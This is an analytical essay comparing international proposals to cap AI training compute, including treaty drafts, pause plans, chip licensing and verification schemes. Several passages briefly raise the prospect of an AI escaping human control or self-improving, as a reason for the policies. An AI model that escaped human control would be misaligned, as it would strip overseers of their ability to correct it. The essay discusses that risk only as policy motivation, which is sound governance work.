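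MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates, using models from 2023 to 2025, that training efficiency improves 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing ability shrinks, which is what a falling cap has to offset. One reader thought the estimate too high, because developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests, and test questions leak into the training data. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the gain at only about 1.6-fold a year, but it holds the data and model size fixed, so its figure leaves out improvements in data, which may be the larger part of the gain.

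The table applies these rates to a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP. The last column gives the time until one H100 could complete the largest permitted run in 30 days.

| Yearly gain | Source | Cap after 2 years (FLOP) | Cap after 5 years (FLOP) | 16-chip limit shrinks to one chip | Cap is a month's work for one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 3.9 × 10^23 | 9.5 × 10^22 | 5.9 years | 12.7 years |
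| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 2.5 years | 5.4 years |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 1.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^19 | 1.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 60 | MIRI, upper figure | 2.8 × 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 8 months | 1.5 years |

At Ho's best guess for the rate of efficiency gains, one H100 could complete a run at the five-year cap in under three hours. An H100 is a data-centre chip, but a computer ten times slower would need only about one more year of such gains to do the same, or two years if the gain is 3-fold a year.

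### Why nobody can agree on the rate

To measure efficiency gains, researchers need to know how much compute each model used, how capable it is and when it came out. Companies often keep the amount of compute secret, and models soon get nearly full marks on any given test, so few tests stay useful long enough to show a trend. Some studies fit a line through only a handful of models. Epoch AI mentions one estimate of a 30,000-fold gain per year, which Ho dismisses as an outlier.

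More elaborate statistics don't settle how fast training is becoming more efficient. In earlier work, Ho assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. A critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Ho still thinks several-fold a year is about right, since different approaches agree on it. That estimate is good enough for a general picture of AI progress, but a treaty commission has to choose a specific number.

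An error in the commission's chosen rate compounds each year. If the commission divides the cap by 3 each year while efficiency improves 10-fold, then after three years a model at the cap would be as capable as one trained with 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, roughly the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B. If it divides the cap by 10 each year while efficiency improves 3-fold, a model at the cap after three years would be only as capable as one trained at the start with a 37th of the original cap, and the treaty would be banning harmless work.

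Delay is easier to correct for than a wrong estimate of the rate at which training becomes more efficient, which no margin chosen at the outset can permanently cover. Evidence arrives late because researchers can only study models that developers have already released. If the commission is always one year behind but otherwise correct, its cap is too high by a constant factor, 3 or 10 depending on the rate. The commission could cancel that excess by starting with a lower cap.

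### Small models and large ones

Davidson's point that gains depend on the size of the run has some experimental support. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The study attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the move to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

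If this is right, the figures in the table overstate how fast a cap must fall. Researchers measured them while training runs were growing 4-fold or 5-fold a year, and part of the apparent improvement in methods came from old methods saving more on larger runs. A cap would stop that growth, and as it fell, developers would move down to sizes at which the best methods save less. If a commission saw a 26-fold gain in large runs and divided the cap by 26, it would have cut too far if the gain at the smaller size was only 6-fold.

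The evidence for this is thin. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the study extrapolates the results to 10^23. Ho doesn't consider the argument decisive. He points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily. A cap on training runs doesn't stop companies from improving their data.

Developers could also get around part of each cut by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities and needed about 3 per cent of the compute used to train the original. If a treaty left existing large models in use, companies could distil them into new models that fit under the lower cap. The new models wouldn't be much more capable than the old ones, but small training runs would look much more efficient, and the commission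 would have to decide whether to cut the cap in response.

### How much time a falling cap buys

Yudkowsky thought that making superintelligence safe could reasonably take at least 30 years. If training efficiency tripled every year, a cap that started at 10^24 FLOP would fall to about five billion FLOP in that time, which an H100 can perform in five millionths of a second. The gains must slow before the cap falls that far, because five billion operations would barely be enough to adjust each weight of even a small language model once. Nobody knows whether the gains will slow before the cap is low enough to restrict ordinary computers.

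Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible once a single consumer GPU can train a catastrophically dangerous model. This may happen later than the dates in the table, which assume that governments want to hold ability at its starting level. If, for example, dangerous models needed the equivalent of 10^27 FLOP in the starting year, one H100 could train such a model in a month after about 12 years at a 3-fold gain, or between five and six years at 10-fold, both well short of 30 years.

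The overhang also grows faster than under a fixed cap. If the largest possible run grows 5-fold a year while the cap falls 3-fold, the ratio between them grows 15-fold a year. After two years, a country that broke the agreement could jump to a run 225 times the permitted size, compared with 25 times under a fixed cap.

A cut may come too late to help, because lowering the cap doesn't remove a dangerous model already trained under the old one. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, and that a country could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. This is a reason to lower the cap faster than the best estimate of efficiency gains suggests. But a commission that planned for a 50-fold yearly gain, the top of Ho's range, would be trying to police month-long jobs on single chips after about 18 months, perhaps unnecessarily.

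The remaining option is to slow the efficiency gains themselves. Barnett expects governments would need some restrictions on AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months, and MIRI's 2025 draft agreement includes them alongside its cap. Inspectors would then have to monitor researchers as well as chips. Barnett suggests regular interviews with researchers, and thinks it helps that few people can currently advance frontier AI. That advantage would disappear if AI systems could do the research.

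## The 2023 draft treaty with a ban above 10^24 operations

In November 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil of the campaign group Control AI published the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, a full legal text. Yudkowsky's article and the open letter had not given governments a text to sign. The treaty's fourteen articles include starting levels for two compute limits, and governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits. A month earlier, in *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) had explained the figure for the main limit and set out a timetable. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) had proposed letting one international institution train models above the limit, but the treaty does not include this exemption.

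### The three tiers

The draft treaty would impose no compute-based duties on models trained with less than 10^21 FLOP, the Danger Threshold. It would require governments to regulate models between that level and the Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Above the Moratorium Threshold, governments would have to ban training, possession and use by both civilians and the military.

The middle tier starts at 10^21 FLOP, low enough that many university researchers would need to comply. MIRI estimates that a run of this size costs about a thousand dollars, and a single H100 could finish it in 12 days. Anyone who uses such a model would also need to comply, because the treaty requires both users and developers to show proper safeguards. Its examples of safeguards, such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous abilities, make little sense for a shop that uses a chatbot.

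Each government would write its own rules for this tier. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil proposed a stricter approach that would require companies to provide positive evidence of safety before training. For example, a company might have to show that it understands how its model reaches conclusions, or that getting around the model's safeguards would cost more than $100,000. But they concede that experts don't know how to show that a model is safe in this sense, so a government that required such evidence would in practice ban everything above 10^21 FLOP. The treaty's looser wording avoids that, but it would let a lenient government approve almost anything below 10^24 FLOP.

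Because the treaty bans possession and use as well as training, it also covers models that a country buys or steals. It makes no exception for models that already exist. GPT-4 was far above the limit and had been on sale for eight months, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw it if the United States had joined. Today the ban would also apply to everyone who has downloaded gpt-oss-120B. The treaty has no procedure for declaring or destroying existing models above the limit.

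Another clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much compute they used. This could catch a dangerous model trained very efficiently, but governments would struggle to apply it. The treaty defines human-level AI as AI that matches people at a wide variety of intellectual tasks, but gives no test for this. Miotti and Wasil cite GPT-4's score at the 90th percentile on the bar exam as a sign that AI had already reached human level on some tasks. Governments could disagree about whether the clause bans most modern chatbots or no existing system.

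The draft treaty counts only 32-bit operations, but developers now do most training with shorter, less precise numbers. A literal reading of the limit would therefore exclude most of the computation in a modern training run.

### Reporting chips and stopping training runs

Each government would report the amount and location of its "large concentrations of advanced hardware". Inspectors could then treat an undeclared site as evidence of a violation. But the treaty doesn't define "large concentrations", as an early reader of the draft pointed out. Its definition of advanced hardware is also broad, covering any powerful chip that can be used to build a model above the Danger Threshold, which includes a single H100.

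About 390 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, and 32 could do it in a year. To catch slow training runs, "large" would have to mean a few dozen chips. A government that reported only sites with 10,000 chips could argue that it was complying while leaving dozens of smaller sites unreported.

It is also unclear who would receive the reports. Governments would negotiate in good faith to create an agency to verify compliance and to set rules for independent investigators, but the treaty sets no deadline for either. Until they agree, each government would mostly check its own compliance. Governments would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. The treaty's protections for whistleblowers may be more useful at first, because an employee could reveal a secret project before the agency exists.

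Governments would also have to prepare and test emergency plans for stopping a training run before or immediately after it crosses the Moratorium Threshold, and for cutting off access to a dangerous model. Miotti and Wasil suggest a drill every few months. In one example drill, officials imagine that a new way of prompting ChatGPT lets users carry out highly dangerous cyberattacks. They contact OpenAI and have it take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

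Drills like this would show whether officials know whom to call and how long a shutdown takes. They would help little with a model that people have downloaded, since no company can switch off every copy. The treaty only requires tests "at regular intervals". It sets no maximum time for stopping a run and doesn't require governments to let others observe the tests, so a country could hold drills for years without giving its rivals any reason to trust those drills.

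### Joining and leaving

The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it, so it would be easy to start and no single government could block it by staying out. But if those two countries had no AI industry, the treaty would be in force without restricting any frontier developer. The Existential Risk Observatory, in *New AI safety treaty paper out*, argues that an AI safety treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective. Miotti and Wasil's draft could have required both to ratify before it took effect. Without that requirement, a country with leading AI companies that joined early would be bound while its main rivals were not.

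A country could leave the treaty if, in its own judgment, "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. It would have to give six months' notice and explain what those events were. The wording comes from arms control treaties. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons also had a six-month notice period, and that the United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

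Finke recommends a shorter notice period of four months for withdrawing from an AI agreement. A country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to match the members, who would then need to leave in time to stay ahead, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A longer period works better when the departing country is the threat, because the other members would want as much warning as possible. The treaty doesn't limit data centres, so a country could give notice, keep building for six months and start a huge training run the day its withdrawal took effect.

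Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, but drafters can't assume that when a treaty starts with two members.

### Why 10^24?

In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil give several reasons for putting the ban at 10^24 FLOP, which they describe as around the size of ChatGPT. Better hardware has driven much of AI's progress, and the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1998 forecast implied that computers would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. GPT-4 already did as well as people on several difficult exams. Shane Legg, a founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. New methods were also making models more capable for the same compute. The vast majority of AI development needed far less than 10^24 FLOP.

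These are reasons to set a limit soon and not far above the models of the time, but they support 10^23 or 10^25 as much as 10^24. Moravec's forecast concerned how fast a computer runs, whereas the treaty limits the total number of operations in a training run, and a slow computer can reach any total if it runs for long enough. The exam results came from a model well above the limit. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the advocacy group PauseAI chose 10^25 for its own threshold.

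Miotti and Wasil also reverse the risks of setting the limit too low and too high. They write that a limit that is too low could let someone develop AGI outside the approved institution, and that one that is too high would delay safe work, but a lower limit forbids more.

### A treaty within twelve months

Miotti and Wasil wrote *Taking control* for the British summit of November 2023. They wanted governments to replace the voluntary safety policies that AI companies had begun to publish. Under these policies, a company could keep scaling up until tests showed its models were dangerous. Miotti and Wasil complained that a company could even break its own policy if it thought a competitor was being reckless.

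Under Miotti and Wasil's plan, either the United States or Britain would first cap training compute, for instance by executive order, and build an emergency shutdown system. That country would then draft a treaty and present it at another summit six months after the British one. Most of the major AI powers would sign by November 2024, a year after the British summit. Miotti and Wasil cited polls showing public support for slowing AI down, and thought it would be too late to act once the danger was imminent.

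The second summit took place roughly on schedule, in South Korea in May 2024, but governments didn't adopt the treaty there. The plan had already failed at its first step, because no country had adopted a compute cap. President Biden's executive order and the AI Act set only reporting thresholds. The order's threshold was 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the level at which Miotti and Wasil wanted a ban, and the AI Act's was 10^25 FLOP, ten times that level.

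In 2024, governments agreed on the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which Scholefield and colleagues describe as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It contains no compute limit. They also cite researchers who considered a new international agreement infeasible in the near future because countries compete with each other and treaties are slow to negotiate and ratify. A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's announcement said that leading countries rarely give up an advantage, and that the United States had seemed less willing to bind itself after the third summit, in Paris, than after the first two.

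Miotti's revised version of *Taking control*, dated 30 September 2025, makes almost no substantive changes. It lists Miotti as the only author, credits the treaty to Miotti alone and drops a reference to an article by Wasil. It still proposes a ban above 10^24 FLOP and still schedules the major powers to sign within a year of the British summit, although that deadline had passed eleven months earlier. It also keeps the reversed explanation of limits that are too low or too high. Leaving the limit unchanged for two years is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that the limit must change as methods improve.

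### One institution above the limit

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only organisation allowed to train models above 10^24 FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues borrow Dalrymple's Frontier and Horizon thresholds as one way to set the boundaries. Member countries would order cloud-computing companies to block anyone else's training runs above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this would need no new domestic monitoring because cloud companies already track the size of training runs, but no cloud company could block a developer that uses its own data centres. In the longer term, members would also monitor AI chips and restrict exports to countries that refused to join.

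MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4. Its researchers would look for designs that are easier to understand and whose abilities have known limits. They would move on to more capable models only after proving the existing ones safe. If they couldn't, they would stop and wait for new evidence. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries from specialised AI systems.

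The site would have no connection to the internet. Researchers would work in separate groups, undergo strict background checks and face prison for leaking secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest locating the site in a neutral country such as Singapore. They cite the Manhattan Project, which had about 130,000 workers at its peak, as evidence that a very large project can keep a secret, but Soviet spies obtained plans for the bomb.

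The paper acknowledges that a single centre might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups, so it also discusses a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be harder to secure. Some safety research could also be dangerous if it leaked. For example, a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model could make the largest models much more capable. The paper doesn't discuss whether governments would agree to any of this.

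They also give no voting rules for deciding when MAGIC may build a more powerful model, although that would be its most important decision. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), Forethought complains that most policy proposals of this scale stay very high-level, and includes a plain-English draft treaty for its own version of an international project.

### Should anyone be exempt?

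Miotti and Wasil's treaty gives MAGIC no exemption from the ban. The treaty would eventually create an agency to study highly powerful AI. The agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely, but the treaty doesn't specify whether it could train models above the limit to gather that evidence.

The early reader who asked about "large concentrations" was glad to see no exemption. The reader thought a cap is needed because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, whether they are a company, an army or an international consortium. An AI that escaped human control would be equally dangerous whoever had built it, and security measures might not contain it. If the limit is low enough that exceeding it is certainly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects, and if it is too high for anyone to be sure, MAGIC shouldn't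 exceed it either. The reader also thought that people could accept a rule with no exceptions, but not one that exempts a favoured group.

Miotti and Wasil argue that MAGIC could study how to control powerful AI without being drawn into a race, because nobody else could legally compete with it. It could stop to investigate a problem, whereas a company that did so might lose its lead. MAGIC would also give governments something to gain from the treaty, since the ban could eventually lead to AI that is both useful and safe.

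In 2023 millions of people were using GPT-4, so letting a secure laboratory study models of that size would have added little risk. The reader's objection is much stronger for models that use more compute than any existing one. MAGIC is supposed to prove each model safe before going further, but Miotti and Wasil concede that nobody knows how to do that. If MAGIC followed this rule, it might never get past GPT-4's level and would hardly need the exemption. Its members could also grow impatient and relax the rule, in which case MAGIC would be taking the risk that the ban was meant to prevent.

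A second, higher limit that applied even to the international institution, like the one in Bilge's blueprint, TAISC, would deal with part of this. Scholefield and colleagues also describe a framework convention by Cass-Beggs and others, which uses levels of risk instead of FLOP.

| Proposal | Only an international institution may develop models above | Nobody may develop models above |
|---|---|---|
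| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | No exemption | 10^24 FLOP |
| MAGIC | 10^24 FLOP | No fixed limit |
| Bilge's blueprint | 10^23 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Cass-Beggs and others' convention | "Tolerable" risk | "Unacceptable" risk, until adequate controls exist |

A fixed upper limit would let researchers study models similar to those already in use but would stop them from going much further. Like any other cap, it would have to fall as methods improved.

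Another objection concerns MAGIC's power, and would apply even if it never lost control of an AI. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, a post on LessWrong, argues that whoever controlled the world's supply of compute would hold great power, with a substantial risk of permanent authoritarian rule. MAGIC would also have a monopoly on the most capable AI. Finke thinks that governments would be unlikely to create a global project because it could become powerful compared with any single member state. If the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could also hold up the whole project by refusing.

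Miotti continued to favour an international project. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan he wrote with Bilge and two others, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while governments build stable international institutions. One reader saw its core idea as a variant of a Manhattan Project for AI, with a ban on competitors.

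## Pauses that depend on conditions

A conditional pause can start immediately and last until someone shows that larger models are safe, or it can start only when tests show that they are dangerous. The choice matters most when nobody can tell whether a model is safe, because the developer has to wait under an immediate pause but may continue under a triggered one. The advocacy group PauseAI wants an immediate pause, while the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory has proposed a triggered one.

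### Pausing now

PauseAI (2024) proposed that nobody train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can guarantee its safety. A system counts as more powerful if it uses more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or is expected to be more capable than GPT-4. Narrow systems, such as those that recognise cancer in images, would be exempt.

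GPT-4 used about twice the permitted compute, so the limit would stop anyone from repeating its training run. But the limit was already too loose to hold AI at GPT-4's level when PauseAI published this version of its proposal in October 2024. If training efficiency improves 3-fold a year, developers could have matched GPT-4 with 10^25 FLOP about eight months after its release in March 2023. By October 2024, a 10^25 FLOP run would have been equivalent to using nearly three times GPT-4's compute at the time of its release.

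The rule about expected capabilities would close this gap. It works like a falling limit, but nobody has to estimate how fast the limit should fall, because the rule applies however little compute a model uses. It is also the hardest part to apply. Scholefield and colleagues report that PauseAI acknowledges that capabilities are hard to predict and that this rule may be hard to enforce.

PauseAI wants governments to agree on a treaty at an international summit and every UN member to sign it. The treaty would create an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval to release any model, and to train one above a low size threshold, such as a billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, so the agency would have to review many training runs by universities and small companies.

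Individual countries could pause before there is a treaty, and PauseAI particularly wants the United States, or even just California, to do so. But PauseAI doesn't expect any country to give up its competitive advantage for long while others haven't paused.

PauseAI proposes a pause that could end only once developers know how to build more powerful systems safely and those systems are under democratic control. The organization considers superintelligence too powerful for any single company or country to control. It also accepts that researchers may never solve the safety problem, in which case the pause would be permanent.

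PauseAI expects training costs to keep falling until someone could train a superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars. It therefore suggests limiting improvements in chips and restricting the publication of more efficient training methods, much as governments do with illegal pornography. Both measures would affect far more people than a cap on the largest training runs.

### How a pause button might work

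PauseAI lists ways to detect a forbidden training run, such as tracking chips, monitoring energy use and rewarding whistleblowers. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who include Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI, give a much more detailed plan in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They prefer a compute limit to tests for dangerous capabilities because testers can't look for dangers that nobody has thought of. They mention 10^25 FLOP as a possible starting limit.

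A panel of experts would meet regularly to revise the limit. It would give new models a broad set of capability tests and adjust the limit when a model reached a given score with less compute than before. Tests are more useful for adjusting the limit than for triggering a pause, because measuring efficiency only requires comparing models on known tasks. The tests would still be imprecise, so Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin.

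The first group of measures would build the limit into the chips. In the most ambitious version, manufacturers would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that monitors it. This processor would attach to each intermediate result a record of the computation used to produce it. Adding up these records would give the total FLOP used to make a model, and the chips would stop when the total reached the cap. The records would need to accompany the results because, if each chip counted only its own work, a developer could evade the cap by splitting a large run into many small ones. The technology is still a concept and needs several years of research.

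Under offline licensing, each chip would get a budget of FLOP. After using it up, the chip would shut down or slow sharply until an authority renewed its licence. The authority could impose a pause by refusing renewals, even for chips with no internet connection. Offline licensing could be ready within a year, through an update to the software built into existing chips, but a skilled attacker might tamper with that software or forge a licence.

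The authority would also have to know which chips work together. If each licence covered a month of normal work, about 3,900 H100s could together complete a run of 10^25 FLOP before any licence needed renewal.

Data centres could also limit the connections between chips, for example with slow cables, so that no connected group is large enough for a forbidden run. But researchers at Google DeepMind have shown that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the connection speed it used to need, so Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that this measure will stay useful for long.

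Chips could also encrypt a model's weights during training, so that nobody could use the model elsewhere without a key from an oversight body. This would make theft or a hasty release harder, but wouldn't stop the company that trained the model from using it internally.

The second group of measures would trace chips from the factory to the user. Governments would track the machines and materials that chipmakers need, such as the lithography machines that print the smallest circuits. Chipmakers would report their production and sales to a global registry. Each chip would have a unique identifier linked to its owner, location and declared use. Tracking chips after they are sold is probably the hardest part, because factories make millions a year and the chips are easy to move.

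Cloud companies would have to check who their largest customers are and what they want the compute for. Banks already do similar checks, and American authorities fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 for failing to do them properly.

Finally, governments would limit how many chips companies can make and who can buy them. They could set yearly production quotas, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled drugs, and require export licences that limit how many chips each foreign buyer gets. Quotas would also reduce the overhang after a pause, since fewer unused chips could pile up.

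Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible way to verify an agreement, followed by remote sensing, such as by satellite, then inspections, and finally hardware-based methods. An early pause would therefore depend mostly on records and inspectors, as arms control does, and much less on chips that switch themselves off. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't assume that the political will or the technology exists yet. They are encouraged by the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, though they acknowledge that the nuclear treaty failed to stop North Korea.

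### Twenty years without superintelligence

*A Narrow Path*, which Miotti and Bilge wrote with Dave Kasten and James Newport, proposes a plan with three phases. In Phase 0, called Safety, countries pass laws to enforce the 20-year ban on superintelligence. In Phase 1, Stability, they build an international system strong enough to survive rivalry between countries. In Phase 2, Flourishing, researchers develop a science of intelligence and use it to build powerful AI that people can control.

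Miotti explained the choice of 20 years in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He called the number a "forcing function" because a definite length made the drafters check whether their measures would hold that long. Twenty years also allows for how slowly governments work. The plan estimates that superintelligence could arrive within 3 to 15 years, so the ban would have to outlast that period. Companies could still develop other AI during the ban, and Miotti expected it to automate most work.

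The ban applies only to superintelligence, so some large training runs would remain legal. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short brief for governments, describes a licensing system for these runs. A developer would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which Miotti proposed an outright ban in 2023. To get a licence, the developer would have to present detailed plans for reducing risks, including how it would shut the system down.

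Data centres would need a separate licence if they could perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of 100 H100s. Just below that speed, a data centre would take more than three years to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, so the licence would cover any single site where a developer could do such a run in a reasonable time. Licensed data centres would have to track their hardware and check their customers' identities. A third licence would cover applications built on licensed models, and approval would be automatic for applications that didn't make the model significantly more capable.

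*A Narrow Path* would make some systems illegal however little compute they used. These include superintelligent AIs, AIs that can escape from their assigned environment, AIs that improve other AIs, and AIs whose developers can't make a robust argument that they are safe. One reader thought the ban on AIs improving AIs would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. The drafters replied that it covered only AIs produced by mathematical optimisation, not software that people write. But almost all useful modern AI, including ChatGPT, comes from mathematical optimisation.

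ControlAI proposes that an AI Safety Board, with scientific advisers, set the compute thresholds and have the power to change them, but it gives no schedule or formula for lowering them. A threshold couldn't stay fixed for 20 years, because if efficiency tripled every year, the threshold would be about 240 times too high after five years.

Miotti also considers compute only a proxy for intelligence, partly because models can become more capable by using more compute during inference. He would like scientists to develop a real measure of intelligence, as they once did for temperature. Until they do, the regulator would have no reliable way to tell what the ban covers, a problem the 2023 treaty shares.

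### Would China enforce it?

*A Narrow Path* would give national regulators a lot of independence from politicians and the power to stop training runs, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique written for a policy event that ControlAI helped host, argues that this proposal misunderstands China, where independent regulation isn't really a goal. In 2020, for example, the Chinese securities regulator blocked the stock market listing of the financial company Ant Group at the last minute. According to the critique, central authorities had pushed the regulator to act after Ant's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulation.

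Local officials might also protect AI companies that bring growth and prestige to their region. When China tried to reduce air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors.

A company could also try to avoid the licensing system by training several models below the threshold and merging them. Dalrymple's rule of counting the compute behind earlier models would cover this, but only if inspectors knew about the smaller models.

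Finally, China may have less reason to stay in a treaty as it learns to make its own advanced chips. It currently struggles to produce them at scale, so it has more to lose from being cut off from foreign suppliers. The critique compares this with North Korea, which stayed in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty until it could develop nuclear weapons.

These problems might be fixable. China's civil nuclear regulators are part of ministries led by the Communist Party, but they work alongside IAEA inspectors, and by most accounts the system is a success. An AI treaty could likewise require regulators to be competent and open to outside inspection rather than independent. It could offer local officials equipment and training, which would also let the international body see what they were doing. It should also give countries reasons to stay, such as access to advanced chips, from the beginning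 instead of waiting until Phase 1 to deal with defection.

The critique's examples come from finance, pollution and mobile apps, so they show how enforcement could fail but not how likely that is for AI. Companies and governments elsewhere could also evade or leave a treaty, and by the critique's own account, the United States and the leading AI companies may currently be a bigger obstacle than China. The point about independent regulators is the most specific to China and probably the easiest to address by redrafting. Bilge and Kasten gave feedback on a draft of the critique.

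### Waiting for evidence of danger

The Existential Risk Observatory proposed its Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME in November 2024. Members, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. The proposal builds on "if-then commitments", in which developers agree in advance what they will do if tests find certain dangerous capabilities. Bengio, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and others had recommended such commitments.

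The group left it to government AI safety institutes to decide how close is too close. One reader objected that this was presented as a solution even though the institutes would have to work out the crucial details later. The group agreed that much was still undecided, including when to pause.

In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a treaty under which safety institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it as needed. Above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would test models during development, with access to their inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the company's security and risk management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that its development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and it has no exemption for an international laboratory.

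Scholefield and colleagues are less clear about what would happen if the institutes couldn't reach a conclusion. They write that institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, but they require a pause only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which shifts the burden to the institutes. With today's tests, many models might meet neither standard. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that tests can't currently certify a system as safe.

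The article in TIME suggested that developers might have to show that the risk of losing control of a model was below, say, 0.002 per cent a year, which it gave as the accepted level for nuclear reactors. The AI Futures Project's example limit of 1 per cent a month, or about 11 per cent a year, is more than 5,000 times as high. Engineers can estimate the risk from a reactor because they understand how reactors fail, but nobody can do this for advanced AI. A regulator that insisted on such a figure would in practice immediately pause everything above the threshold.

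The institutes would also have to trust one another. Some tests require security clearance and deep access to a model, so perhaps only the institute in the developer's own country could do them. Other countries would then have to accept that institute's results, even though it might be under pressure to protect a national champion. In early 2025 China had no official safety institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

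### Where other proposals agree and disagree

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals and found wide support for using compute to decide which models need attention. The threshold where regulation would start ranges from 10^21 FLOP in Miotti and Wasil's treaty to 10^25 FLOP in PauseAI's. Most proposals set it well below the thresholds in American and European law. Some also use other measures, such as the number of parameters or the amount and quality of training data, but there is no standard way to measure data quality.

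The proposals also disagree about the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide evidence of safety. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will need evidence of danger, and wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause. One such test could be a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Easier tests often can't show this, because a model that answers biology questions well may still be no help in making a weapon. But a convincing trial takes time, and it can give a positive result only once a model has the dangerous capability.

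The researchers who doubt that countries could soon agree on a treaty prefer voluntary standards and declarations that could lead to one later. Others suggest a framework convention, like the one on climate change, in which countries accept broad duties first and negotiate the details afterwards. Robert Trager and others propose that an international organisation certify countries that meet its standards. To stay certified, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Scholefield and colleagues think trade and a share of AI's benefits are the most promising incentives, and cite research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement.

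### Which mistake would be worse?

An immediate pause may give up the benefits of models that would have been safe. A triggered pause may come too late if the tests miss a danger. As a rough comparison, let p be the chance that the next models are catastrophically dangerous and m the chance that tests miss it. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe and B the benefits lost by pausing when the models were safe. Ignoring false alarms and any overhang, an immediate pause is better if

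p × m × L > (1 − p) × B

If p is 10 per cent and m is 20 per cent, for example, an immediate pause is better when a catastrophe would be more than 45 times as bad as losing the benefits. If p is only 0.1 per cent, the catastrophe would have to be about 5,000 times as bad. Someone who thinks the catastrophe would be human extinction may consider it bad enough in both cases. But B grows the longer a pause lasts, and if researchers never learn to make such models safe, B includes everything those models could have offered.

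In 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory thought that existing AI was far below the level at which people might lose control of it. If so, the probability of losing control was close to zero and there was little reason to pause yet. But that probability rises as models improve, and governments would need good tests to notice when it was no longer small. If the tests are poor, a pause that depends on them may not start when it should.

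Governments might also need a year to introduce offline licensing if they waited for a warning before preparing it. At historical rates of growth, effective compute would increase 15-fold in that time. A triggered pause therefore requires much of the system that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe to be in place before anyone finds a danger. Even then, at least one dangerous model would already exist when the pause began, and someone could steal it.

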